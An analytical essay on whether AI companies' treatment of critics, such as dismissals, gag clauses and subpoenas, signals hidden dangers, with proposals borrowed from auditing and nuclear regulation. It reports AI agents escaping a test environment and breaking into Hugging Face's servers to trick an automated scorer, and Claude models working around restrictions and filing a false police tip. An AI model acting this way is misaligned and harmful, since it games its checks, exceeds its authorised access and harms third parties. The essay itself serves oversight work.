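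Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so. Four months later he was still at OpenAI, with the new title of chief futurist. This is evidence that OpenAI does not punish all dissent.

These groups are not known to have been close to exposing any hidden danger. The break-in at Hugging Face the following summer does not show that the subpoenas were a warning, because the groups were arguing about who should control OpenAI and about a state law, while the break-in resulted from poor containment of models during testing. If any later trouble counts, almost every hostile act will appear to have been a warning. For example, if a developer has a 50% chance of a serious incident each year, however it treats its critics, then by chance alone 75% of its hostile acts will precede an incident within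 two years.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 July | OpenAI's AI agents attack Hugging Face |
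| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, before anyone has traced it to OpenAI |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible and says so publicly the next day |
| 29 July | OpenAI announces an outside assessment by METR and Redwood Research |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes further incidents that two outside testing partners had found |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its own report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |
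| 3 September | OpenAI releases a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and discloses that it is "less monitorable" |
| 1 October | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has dismissed three safety staff |
| 8 October | The three publish a letter about their dismissal |
| 9 October | OpenAI publicly defends the dismissals |
| 22 October | METR reports gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring |

METR and Redwood, both nonprofit research groups, acted here as outside evaluators, which independently test a developer's models or safety practices. OpenAI (2026) had promised on 29 July that the two groups would publish the terms of their engagement as well as their findings. It had also said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) that independent assessments protect against blind spots.

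METR and Redwood's assessment corrected OpenAI's first account of the attack. OpenAI had said that the models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. A company trying to control the story would have had good reason to withhold those messages from evaluators. OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and METR thanked it for setting "an excellent precedent".

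OpenAI also limited what the evaluators examined. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days on its premises, mostly studying the week from 7 to 13 July, although the agents' activities had begun in May. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

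Senator Richard Blumenthal took up both points in a letter to Altman on 9 September (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He cited the New York Times for the claim that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit. He also asked why the company had not disclosed the German website earlier, since the researchers who found it suggested that OpenAI had known about it by June.

A narrow scope is not a hostile response as defined here, because OpenAI gave METR new access and did not take it away. It still leaves outsiders with less information. Both a company with something to hide in May or June and a sound company that needed an answer within a month would have wanted the same limit. These explanations would be easier to tell apart if METR had asked for the earlier records and OpenAI had refused. Blumenthal asked Altman whether that had happened.

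### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives each person's account of what happened.

Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the mailbox for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed it when she asked, after she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. The three denied leaking concerns about GPT-6 Astra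 to The Information, which had published an article on the subject on 1 September.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. In a statement in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published the specific violations.

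The dismissals gave no early warning of the Hugging Face problem. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in ten weeks before the Journal reported the dismissals, and METR's report had been public for five weeks. The dismissals also did not reveal that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor, which OpenAI had disclosed at the model's release and Korbak had discussed in a public post that Blumenthal cited.

METR's report of 22 October is the only major finding that came out afterwards. One employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR reported that they found a number of new vulnerabilities. Someone who read the dismissals as a sign of trouble with monitoring would have been three weeks ahead of that report. But OpenAI's August report had already made clear that its monitoring failed during the break-in, so the public knew roughly what the problem was.

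A sound company might dismiss an employee for reading an executive's email or for passing confidential material to outsiders. It would be less likely to dismiss one for doing an assigned job, or for failing to fix an access setting that the IT department was responsible for. To tell which of these happened, the public would need to see the policies OpenAI applied, Korbak's messages to METR and the records of Wang's access, all of which OpenAI has. METR could also say whether it received anything that OpenAI had told Korbak to withhold.

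The dismissals could harm safety even if OpenAI's reasons were good. The three wrote in their letter that colleagues had become afraid to speak, and warned that the company might use their case to end its work with METR or give evaluators much less access. METR's critical report was published two weeks later, which is some evidence against the warning about METR and access, but the testing had taken place earlier and is a poor guide to future access. It is harder to check whether colleagues are afraid to speak, because employees who keep quiet out of fear are unlikely to tell anyone. OpenAI could reduce that fear by explaining to its staff exactly which contacts with evaluators it permits, which would not require publishing anyone's personnel file.

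OpenAI has improved in one respect since 2024. Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave detailed public accounts within days of leaving. The old exit agreement would have barred anyone who signed it from doing so.

### When the stated reason is a leak

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner had sent board members a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets.

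He says the alleged leak was a document about safety planning that he had shared with outside researchers for comment. He also says, in an account quoted in the blog post *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, that OpenAI told him he was getting "a firing and not a warning" because of the security memo. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

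This case has the best timing of any at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner's dismissal was public in April 2024, three months before the Times reported the 2023 hack. An observer who responded to the dismissal of someone worried about security by examining OpenAI's security would have been investigating the right problem. However, the hack was already over a year old, and Aschenbrenner's account of the memo did not appear until June, so outsiders had only about a month of useful warning before the Times report.

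Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who led its research on AI ethics, in February 2021, saying she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated her colleague Timnit Gebru.

Companies may keep citing confidentiality violations when they remove safety researchers because these researchers handle sensitive documents and often work with people outside the company, which gives them more opportunities than most employees to break the rules. The other possible explanation is that the rules are so broad that a company can find a violation by almost anyone it wants to remove.

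Suppose that a company has 100 employees, ten of them critics, and that 60% of each group has broken some rule about information. That makes six critics and 54 others. If the company dismisses three of those critics and one of the others, everyone it dismissed will have broken a rule, but the critics who broke rules will have been 27 times as likely to lose their jobs as the others who did. Proof of a violation therefore doesn't show whether a dismissal was retaliation. An investigator would need the company's disciplinary records, including how it treated employees who committed similar violations but hadn't criticised it.

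OpenAI also dismissed a safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company's stated reason was that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". She was objecting to a plan that OpenAI had announced, so her dismissal did not reveal a hidden problem.

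### Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024, after a public challenge on the forum LessWrong, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote there that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company had begun removing the clauses in June, and that it would not enforce existing ones against anyone with safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could say they had signed one.

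According to McCandlish, Anthropic never tied these terms to vested equity. If so, an employee who refused to sign would lose only the severance pay, which makes Anthropic's clauses less coercive than OpenAI's. But Anthropic began to remove them only after Vox had exposed OpenAI's, and neither company voluntarily disclosed its clauses while they were in force. Nobody has linked Anthropic's clauses to a particular hidden danger.

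Anthropic faced a much more public critic in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science research, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

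Anthropic answered that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development, as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported. Anthropic gave some reasons for its denial and did not attack Coxon. Its restraint is slightly more informative because it was considering going public at the time. The news reports were published too early to show how Anthropic later treated the employees who had agreed with him.

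Anthropic's restraint towards Coxon is also weak evidence that it had nothing to hide. He complained that companies were racing to build dangerous systems, and Anthropic has long said such systems are dangerous. He did not accuse Anthropic of concealing a particular fault. A company may tolerate criticism of its whole industry and still resist questions about a specific failure.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems. Representative Greg Casar asked both companies for details and was dissatisfied with both answers. Representative Casar's office (2026) told Anthropic on 2 September that it had not released its logs or fully answered most of his questions, including how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised container.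 Casar also complained to OpenAI about missing logs, although his office acknowledged that the company's response had revealed significant security errors. On the scale of responses, refusing to give records to a legislator who cannot compel their release is closer to silence than to hostility.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed more incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

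In one case from July, a Claude model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police treated the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". How much of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip matters more than its total length. Taking weeks to notice is a monitoring failure, while noticing quickly and waiting to tell the people affected is a failure of openness, which is closer to the kind of problem that a developer's response to critics is supposed to reveal. Anthropic did not attack anyone for complaining.

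Anthropic has also let METR review its published risk assessments. In October 2026, METR posted a review of the misalignment section, and in November it posted one on research automation.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google's best-known dispute with an internal critic began in late 2020 over a research paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who led Google's AI ethics team with Mitchell, had written it with colleagues and outside academics. The paper warned that the models absorb prejudice from their training data, use a lot of energy and produce fluent text that people mistake for understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying, including that Google tell her who had objected and why. On 2 December she announced that Google had dismissed her, but Google said it had accepted her resignation.

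Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper fell below the company's standard for publication because it ignored recent work on reducing those problems. He also said it was submitted for review a day before its deadline. A sound company could reject a paper for these reasons. But a dispute about missing references would normally end in a revised draft, and it is hard to see why it should lead to a team leader losing her job.

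The paper came out in March 2021, and many of its warnings drew on research that was already public. The dispute was an early sign in the sense that it came well before large language models became a general concern, when most people outside the field had never used one. But it pointed to weaknesses in the whole technology and gave no reason to think that Google's models were worse than anyone else's.

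In August 2021, Meta, the owner of Facebook, disabled the Facebook accounts of a research team at New York University. The team had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them, and had used the data to show that Facebook was failing to label some political advertisements. Facebook had warned the researchers in October 2020.

Facebook said the extension collected data without permission and that it had to protect users' privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two days later, an FTC official wrote to the company that the order did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The letter ruled out the strongest innocent explanation, that the order required Facebook to act, although Facebook might have been sincerely nervous about outsiders copying data after its history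 of data scandals. The account closures came too late to reveal the flaws in Facebook's labelling, which were already public.

In a later dispute at Meta, Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued the company in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers could access users' data without proper controls and that managers had retaliated against him for reporting it. Meta said that he had left because of poor performance and that the Labor Department had dismissed his earlier complaint. Neither of these Meta cases was about the danger of an AI model, so they are better evidence of how the company responds to critics than of how safe its AI is.

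In 2026, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI allowed METR to test internal models and read non-public evidence. According to METR, the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control over the report itself. This arrangement is much better than refusing outside evaluation, but it lets a company withhold an embarrassing document from the public.

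METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in assessing risk, but not xAI, Elon Musk's company that makes the chatbot Grok. METR may never have asked xAI, so the omission doesn't show that the company refused. But xAI has had fewer opportunities to quarrel with an evaluator or deny one access.

The clearest hostile act connected with xAI came from X, the social network that Musk also controlled and xAI bought in 2025. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on the site. X said the group had obtained data unlawfully and cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". The group's reports were already public when X sued, and they were not about AI.

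In January 2026 users were getting Grok to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. The same campaign group estimated that Grok had made about three million such images in 11 days, some of which appeared to show children. When reporters asked xAI for comment, they received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies." This counts as a smear on the scale, like Babylon's description of its critic as a troll. But xAI had used the same reply for other stories, including trivial ones, so it wasn't evidence about this one. The problem also wasn't hidden, because the images were public.

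xAI has also been strict with an employee. Benjamin De Kraker resigned in February 2025 and said that the company had told him to delete a post ranking its forthcoming model below some of OpenAI's, or lose his job. His post was about how good the model was, and he did not raise a safety concern.

### Cruise and the video that officials may not have seen

Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, is a useful case because lawyers examined its dealings with regulators in detail. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car started to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

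The next day, Cruise employees met officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles and the federal road safety agency. They played a video of the whole event but did not point out the dragging. A poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it. Cruise also did not withdraw a press statement that mentioned the collision but omitted the rest.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published its report in January 2024. More than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They did not find that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive anyone. The report may be lenient on intent, since Cruise paid for it, and later events suggest some caution. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors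 that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The public did not learn that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian until California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, about three weeks after it happened. Cruise's treatment of its critics during those weeks would not have warned anyone. The company did not sue or threaten officials, but showed them the evidence and relied on them to notice the dragging. Its "us versus them" attitude came to light only through the investigation, when the danger was already well known.

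Outsiders had better evidence in the complaints of San Francisco's fire officials, who had said for months before the crash that driverless cars were blocking emergency crews. In September 2023, Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, said people were sensationalising anything its cars did differently from human drivers. His answer was dismissive, but it did not smear the critics, and a company with no hidden safety problems could easily have said the same if it was tired of bad press.

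### What the cases have in common, and whether they can rank developers

| Act | Date | Company's explanation | Was the problem publicly known first? | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: lifelong gag clause tied to equity | Exposed May 2024 | Altman did not know of the provision, and OpenAI never used it | No specific problem identified | What former employees would have said |
| OpenAI: dismissal of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov | April 2024 | Leaks | No, the 2023 hack became public three months later | Whether the security memo decided it |
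| OpenAI: subpoenas to nonprofits | 2025 | Possible links to Musk | No specific problem identified | Why it wanted messages about a state bill |
| OpenAI: dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Reported 1 October 2026 | Mishandling sensitive information | Yes, since July | The specific violations, and how OpenAI treats similar ones |
| Anthropic: non-disparagement terms | Until mid-2024 | Routine terms, which it now regrets | No specific problem identified | How many people signed, and what they would have said |
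| Anthropic: late report of a false police tip (not hostile) | July to October 2026 | Minimal effects | No, the company disclosed it | How much of the delay came after it knew |
| Google: departure of Gebru, dismissal of Mitchell | December 2020, February 2021 | Resignation, then breaches of confidentiality | Partly, in published research | Why a disputed paper ended in a departure |
| Meta: accounts of New York University researchers | August 2021 | Users' privacy | Yes | What else the researchers would have found |
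| X, later part of xAI: lawsuit against campaigners | July 2023 | Misuse of data | Yes | Whether xAI would treat AI evaluators the same way |
| Cruise: silence about the dragging (not hostile) | October 2023 | Officials saw the full video | No, it stayed hidden for about three weeks | How far employees meant officials to miss it |

Only one of these cases, the dismissals of April 2024, involved a visible hostile act that clearly came before the public learned of a related problem, and even there the link between the act and the problem is disputed. That is a poor record for an early warning sign, though this may be partly because most of the cases are recent. A danger that the gag clauses or the subpoenas helped to hide might still come to light.

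The cases are not enough to rank the developers. The table has four hostile acts by OpenAI and one by Anthropic. If the two companies were equally likely to be responsible for each act, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 38% of the time. OpenAI is also older and better known, and reporters have paid more attention to it. A fair comparison would divide each company's hostile acts by the number of serious criticisms it received, but nobody has counted those criticisms.

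Differences in openness also distort the comparison. Outsiders know much about OpenAI's dispute over METR because OpenAI invited METR in. A developer that works with no evaluators has no access to withdraw and no staff assigned to talk to them, so it will never appear in such a table for a dispute of this kind. Ranking companies by their number of known disputes would therefore favor a company that kept all evaluators out.

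## Using the signal to oversee AI labs

An overseer can learn from how AI developers treat their critics without ranking the developers. Financial auditors and nuclear regulators already treat a company's response to critics as a reason to examine that company more closely, and their rules specify who must act and what happens next.

### When a client obstructs its auditor

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for auditing companies listed in the United States. An appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 2401* gives examples of fraud risk factors, which are conditions that should make an auditor more alert to fraud. One of them is a strained relationship between managers and the current or previous auditor, with these signs:

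- frequent disputes over accounting, auditing or reporting
- unreasonable demands, such as too little time to finish the audit
- restrictions on the auditor's access to people, information or the board
- domineering behaviour, especially attempts to influence what the auditor examines or who works on the audit

An auditor who notices such a sign should consider it when working out where the accounts could be false. The appendix doesn't rank its examples by importance, so auditors have to decide how much weight to give a quarrel. The red-flag checklists that Pincus tested had the same weakness.

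The PCAOB's *AS 2810* applies later, when the auditor evaluates the audit results. The auditor must then reassess the risk of fraud, taking into account any refused access, unusual delays, pressure on the audit team, or objections from managers to a private meeting between the auditor and the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts.

The IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised* (2025), an international standard, requires auditors to obtain more persuasive evidence when the risk is higher. It applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. An auditor might visit a site unannounced, assign more experienced staff, or rely less on what managers say and more on outside sources.

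For example, an auditor can write directly to a company's bank to confirm the company's balance. If managers refuse to allow the letter and have no satisfactory reason, the refusal may itself indicate a risk of fraud. In one of the standard's examples, the bank replies that the account does not exist, and the auditor discovers that the company has overstated its cash.

If the company won't give access and the auditor can't get the evidence any other way, the auditor may have to issue a qualified opinion, which makes an exception for whatever they could not check, or a disclaimer, which gives no opinion on the accounts. Neither is an accusation of fraud, but the company can't present its accounts as fully checked. Obstructing the auditor therefore hurts the company even if nobody proves its motive.

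An AI evaluator would need a similar way to report that it could not check something, and an agreed list of the records, models and staff it is entitled to see. Without that list, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer refused access or the contract never covered it. They cannot tell, for example, which of these explains the short period that METR and Redwood examined at OpenAI. The evaluator should also be able to meet independent directors without managers in the room and seek confirmation from third parties. A cloud provider's logs, for instance, could show whether a model had connected to the internet during a test.

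Rules about strained relationships do not help when the auditor and the client get on too well. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million in 2000. *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron* (Winecoff, 2024) recounts that their employees celebrated birthdays together in the office and went on holiday together. Enron collapsed in 2001. So an overseer also has to ask who chose the evaluator, how much the company pays it and what other work it does for the company.

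### When an auditor leaves

A company listed in the United States must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days if its auditor resigns, declines to be reappointed or is dismissed. It reports this under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the public notice that companies file after important events. The company doesn't have to explain why the auditor left, but it must disclose any serious disagreement between them in the past two years over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit, even if they settled it. It must also report certain warnings from the auditor, for example that the auditor could no longer rely on what managers said.

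The company must then show the disclosure to its former auditor and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with it. The company files that letter publicly too, normally within ten business days. A company that hides a disagreement therefore risks having the auditor publicly contradict it.

According to the PCAOB, fraud risks that the auditor raised may need to be disclosed. A prospective new auditor can also ask the old one about possible fraud, but only with the company's permission. If the company refuses, the new auditor has reason to question whether to take the job. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* notes that auditors are expected to consider fraud risk even before accepting a client.

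Such a notice can warn of a problem, but it doesn't prove misconduct, as the case of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, shows. In August 2024 a short seller accused the company of accounting manipulation. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned that October, and the company disclosed in a Form 8-K that the firm was no longer willing to rely on management's representations. The shares fell by about a third in a day. In December a special committee of the board reported that it had found no evidence of misconduct by management. A new auditor approved the accounts in February 2025, although the company acknowledged material weaknesses in its financial controls.

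The resignation was a good reason to examine the company's controls, and because of the rule, everyone knew about it within days. Investors who read it as proof of fraud concluded more than the evidence supported.

Item 4.01 already covers Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company because their shares trade publicly, but it applies only to changes in the firms that audit their accounts. If Google replaced an evaluator that had criticised one of its models, the rule would not require it to tell anyone.

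An AI version would have to define which evaluators count, since a company could otherwise describe an unwelcome one as a consultant on a trial project. It should cover contracts that a company cancels or lets expire, and disagreements over access, publication or results. The evaluator's letter would be useless if a confidentiality clause prevented the evaluator from disagreeing, so the contract would need an exception. Evaluators could ask for these terms now, before any law requires them. The disclosure would still miss some disputes. For example, OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 would not have triggered it, because METR itself had not left.

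### When nuclear workers are afraid to speak

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) forbids nuclear companies to retaliate against workers who raise safety concerns. It can also act without proof of retaliation or unsafe equipment. If complaints and interviews suggest that staff at a plant are afraid to speak up, the NRC can send the owner a "chilling effect letter". In this public letter, the NRC describes the problem and asks for a plan to fix it. Inspectors then follow up.

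In March 2016 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent a letter to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, about its Watts Bar nuclear plant. The NRC had concluded that control room operators feared retaliation if they raised concerns through some of the available channels. TVA had to explain how it would fix this.

In November 2020 the NRC proposed to fine TVA $903,471 over the restart of a Watts Bar reactor five years earlier. The violations included breaking procedures during the restart and later giving the NRC inaccurate or incomplete information about it. The letter came four months after the restart, too late to prevent it. But it directed attention to the right department more than four years before the fine, when the public knew little about what had happened there.

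Such a sequence can be misleading. The San Onofre plant in California received a similar letter in March 2010. In January 2012 one of its new steam generators leaked, and the plant never ran again. Investigators traced the damage mainly to the manufacturer's faulty computer modelling, which frightened staff at the plant did not cause. Anyone who simply listed letters and later failures would still count the San Onofre letter as a correct warning.

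The NRC has sometimes done more than send a letter. In 1996 it ordered the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut to hire an independent body to oversee how it handled employees' concerns. All the plant's reactors were shut down at the time, so the owner had a strong incentive to satisfy the regulator.

An AI regulator would need the right to interview a developer's staff in private, because frightened people are unlikely to complain in front of their managers. It would also need permission to publish concerns before proving a violation, and some power to make the developer respond. A common staff survey, like the one at the nuclear sites, would help it decide where to start.

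Publishing such a letter could backfire if it identified the people who had complained. They would be easier to identify on an AI safety team, which may have a dozen people, than in a nuclear plant department, which may have hundreds. The regulator could publicly describe the problem at the level of the whole company and give the details only to independent directors.

### The auditors that six companies agreed to hire

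On 29 September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

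The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to dates for each commitment. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
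| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene its committee of independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because there is no date by which the auditor has to finish. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the government has announced no way to enforce it.

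Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, likened the accord's processes to the financial controls at large corporations, as IANS reported in *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). But the accord's four layers lack two features of financial auditing, which has detailed standards for what counts as obstruction and informs the public when an auditor leaves. Winecoff warned in 2024 that AI audits had no field-wide professional standards, so a company could hire a firm that would not look too closely, a practice she called "audit washing".

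The companies could adopt most of the missing rules themselves, since the first contracts and internal standards are still new. A contract could let the auditor report every refused request to the board committee, and the committee could ask about refusals at its first meeting. Companies could also promise to announce when an auditor leaves and to publish the auditor's reply. If they all made the same promise, a company that later refused to honour it would stand out.

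The government's AI task force could receive copies. In October it told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It could ask for notices of auditors' departures in the same way, although companies would still be free to decline. Trump has also spoken of a committee of about ten people to monitor the industry, but he had not announced its members or powers when he signed the accord.

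### What whistleblower laws add

California's SB 53, the law at issue in OpenAI's subpoena to Encode, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from silencing or punishing certain employees for reporting a danger. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

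SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a danger may not qualify. Covered employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to deal with the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators, so a safety researcher who took a concern to METR could not rely on SB 53 alone.

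If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. That is a demanding test, and it could reveal disciplinary records that outsiders have been unable to see. But someone has to sue first, and a settlement could keep those records private.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and tell directors about the reports at least once a quarter. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the reports employees make under the law. The summary will combine and anonymise the reports, so it may show how often employees across the industry raise concerns, but not at which companies.

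Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It extends to contractors, suppliers' staff and former employees, so an outside evaluator could qualify. If a company's action harms someone after they make a report, the company has to show that it had another reason for the action. The law protects people who go to the press only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. It is less clear how much the law would help an employee in San Francisco, where many of the relevant staff work.

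The EU's law protects people who report a breach of the law, so it may not protect an employee who has good reason to worry about a model that complies with every rule. Most of the Boeing engineers who questioned MCAS asked whether it was safe, and some might have struggled to name the regulation it broke.

### Scorecards

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades developers on several subjects, including how they handle whistleblowing. Its July 2025 edition found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI had done so after reporters exposed its restrictive exit agreements, so a good mark on transparency can result from a past scandal.

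Scorecards put pressure on companies to publish their policies, which lets outsiders see whether a policy protects people who go to a regulator. But a good policy is easy to write. At Boeing, nearly all the employees surveyed understood how to report undue pressure, but many feared the consequences. A more informative scorecard would cover what happened to the last ten people who used the process. Companies could give this information confidentially to their auditors, who would publish only the totals.

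### What an overseer should record

An overseer needs a record kept as events happen. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without such records and truly independent verification. His argument concerns a proposed federal law on advanced AI, but it applies here too. Such a record also guards against hindsight.

The record should list actions, such as cancelling a researcher's account, and leave out tone. It would omit xAI's automatic "Legacy Media Lies" reply, even though that reply is a smear, because including insults would mostly favor companies with better press officers.

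| Event | What to write down | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Refused or withdrawn access | What the evaluator asked for, when, and the company's answer | Requests that the company granted, and access it gives to friendlier researchers |
| Departure of an evaluator | Who ended the work, any disagreements, and statements from both sides | Evaluators who stayed, and how long contracts normally last |
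| Gag terms | The exact wording, who signed, what they lost by refusing, and whether they can still talk to regulators | The company's earlier terms and those of similar companies |
| Dismissal after a concern | The dates of the concern and the dismissal, and the stated reason | How the company treated similar conduct by people who had raised no concern |
| Lawsuit, subpoena or legal threat | What the company demanded, from whom, and whether it went through with disclosure | Lawsuits over matters unrelated to safety |

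The comparisons in the last column matter as much as the acts. A company that refuses four of 100 access requests has been more open than one that refuses two of three. Every entry should also include the company's explanation and the date when the public first had solid evidence of the underlying problem. Researchers could then measure how much warning the act gave, if any.

Whoever classifies the acts should do so soon after they happen. If they wait until after an accident, knowing about it could influence what they call retaliation. A second person should classify the acts separately, and if the two often disagree, the definitions need revising.

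A table of hostile acts would miss warnings that a company ignored. According to Duball, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored employees' concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. The table would have no entry for this unless the company also punished someone. The overseer should keep a separate log of safety concerns and what the company did about each one. At Boeing, such a log would have included the question about a single faulty sensor, even though nobody had retaliated against the person who asked it.

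The outside auditor is the obvious choice to keep the record of refusals, because it will see them first. But the auditor has a conflict of interest, since the developer pays it and might choose another one next year. Sending a copy of the record to a regulator, or another body the developer can't replace, would reduce that conflict.

### From 5% to 14%

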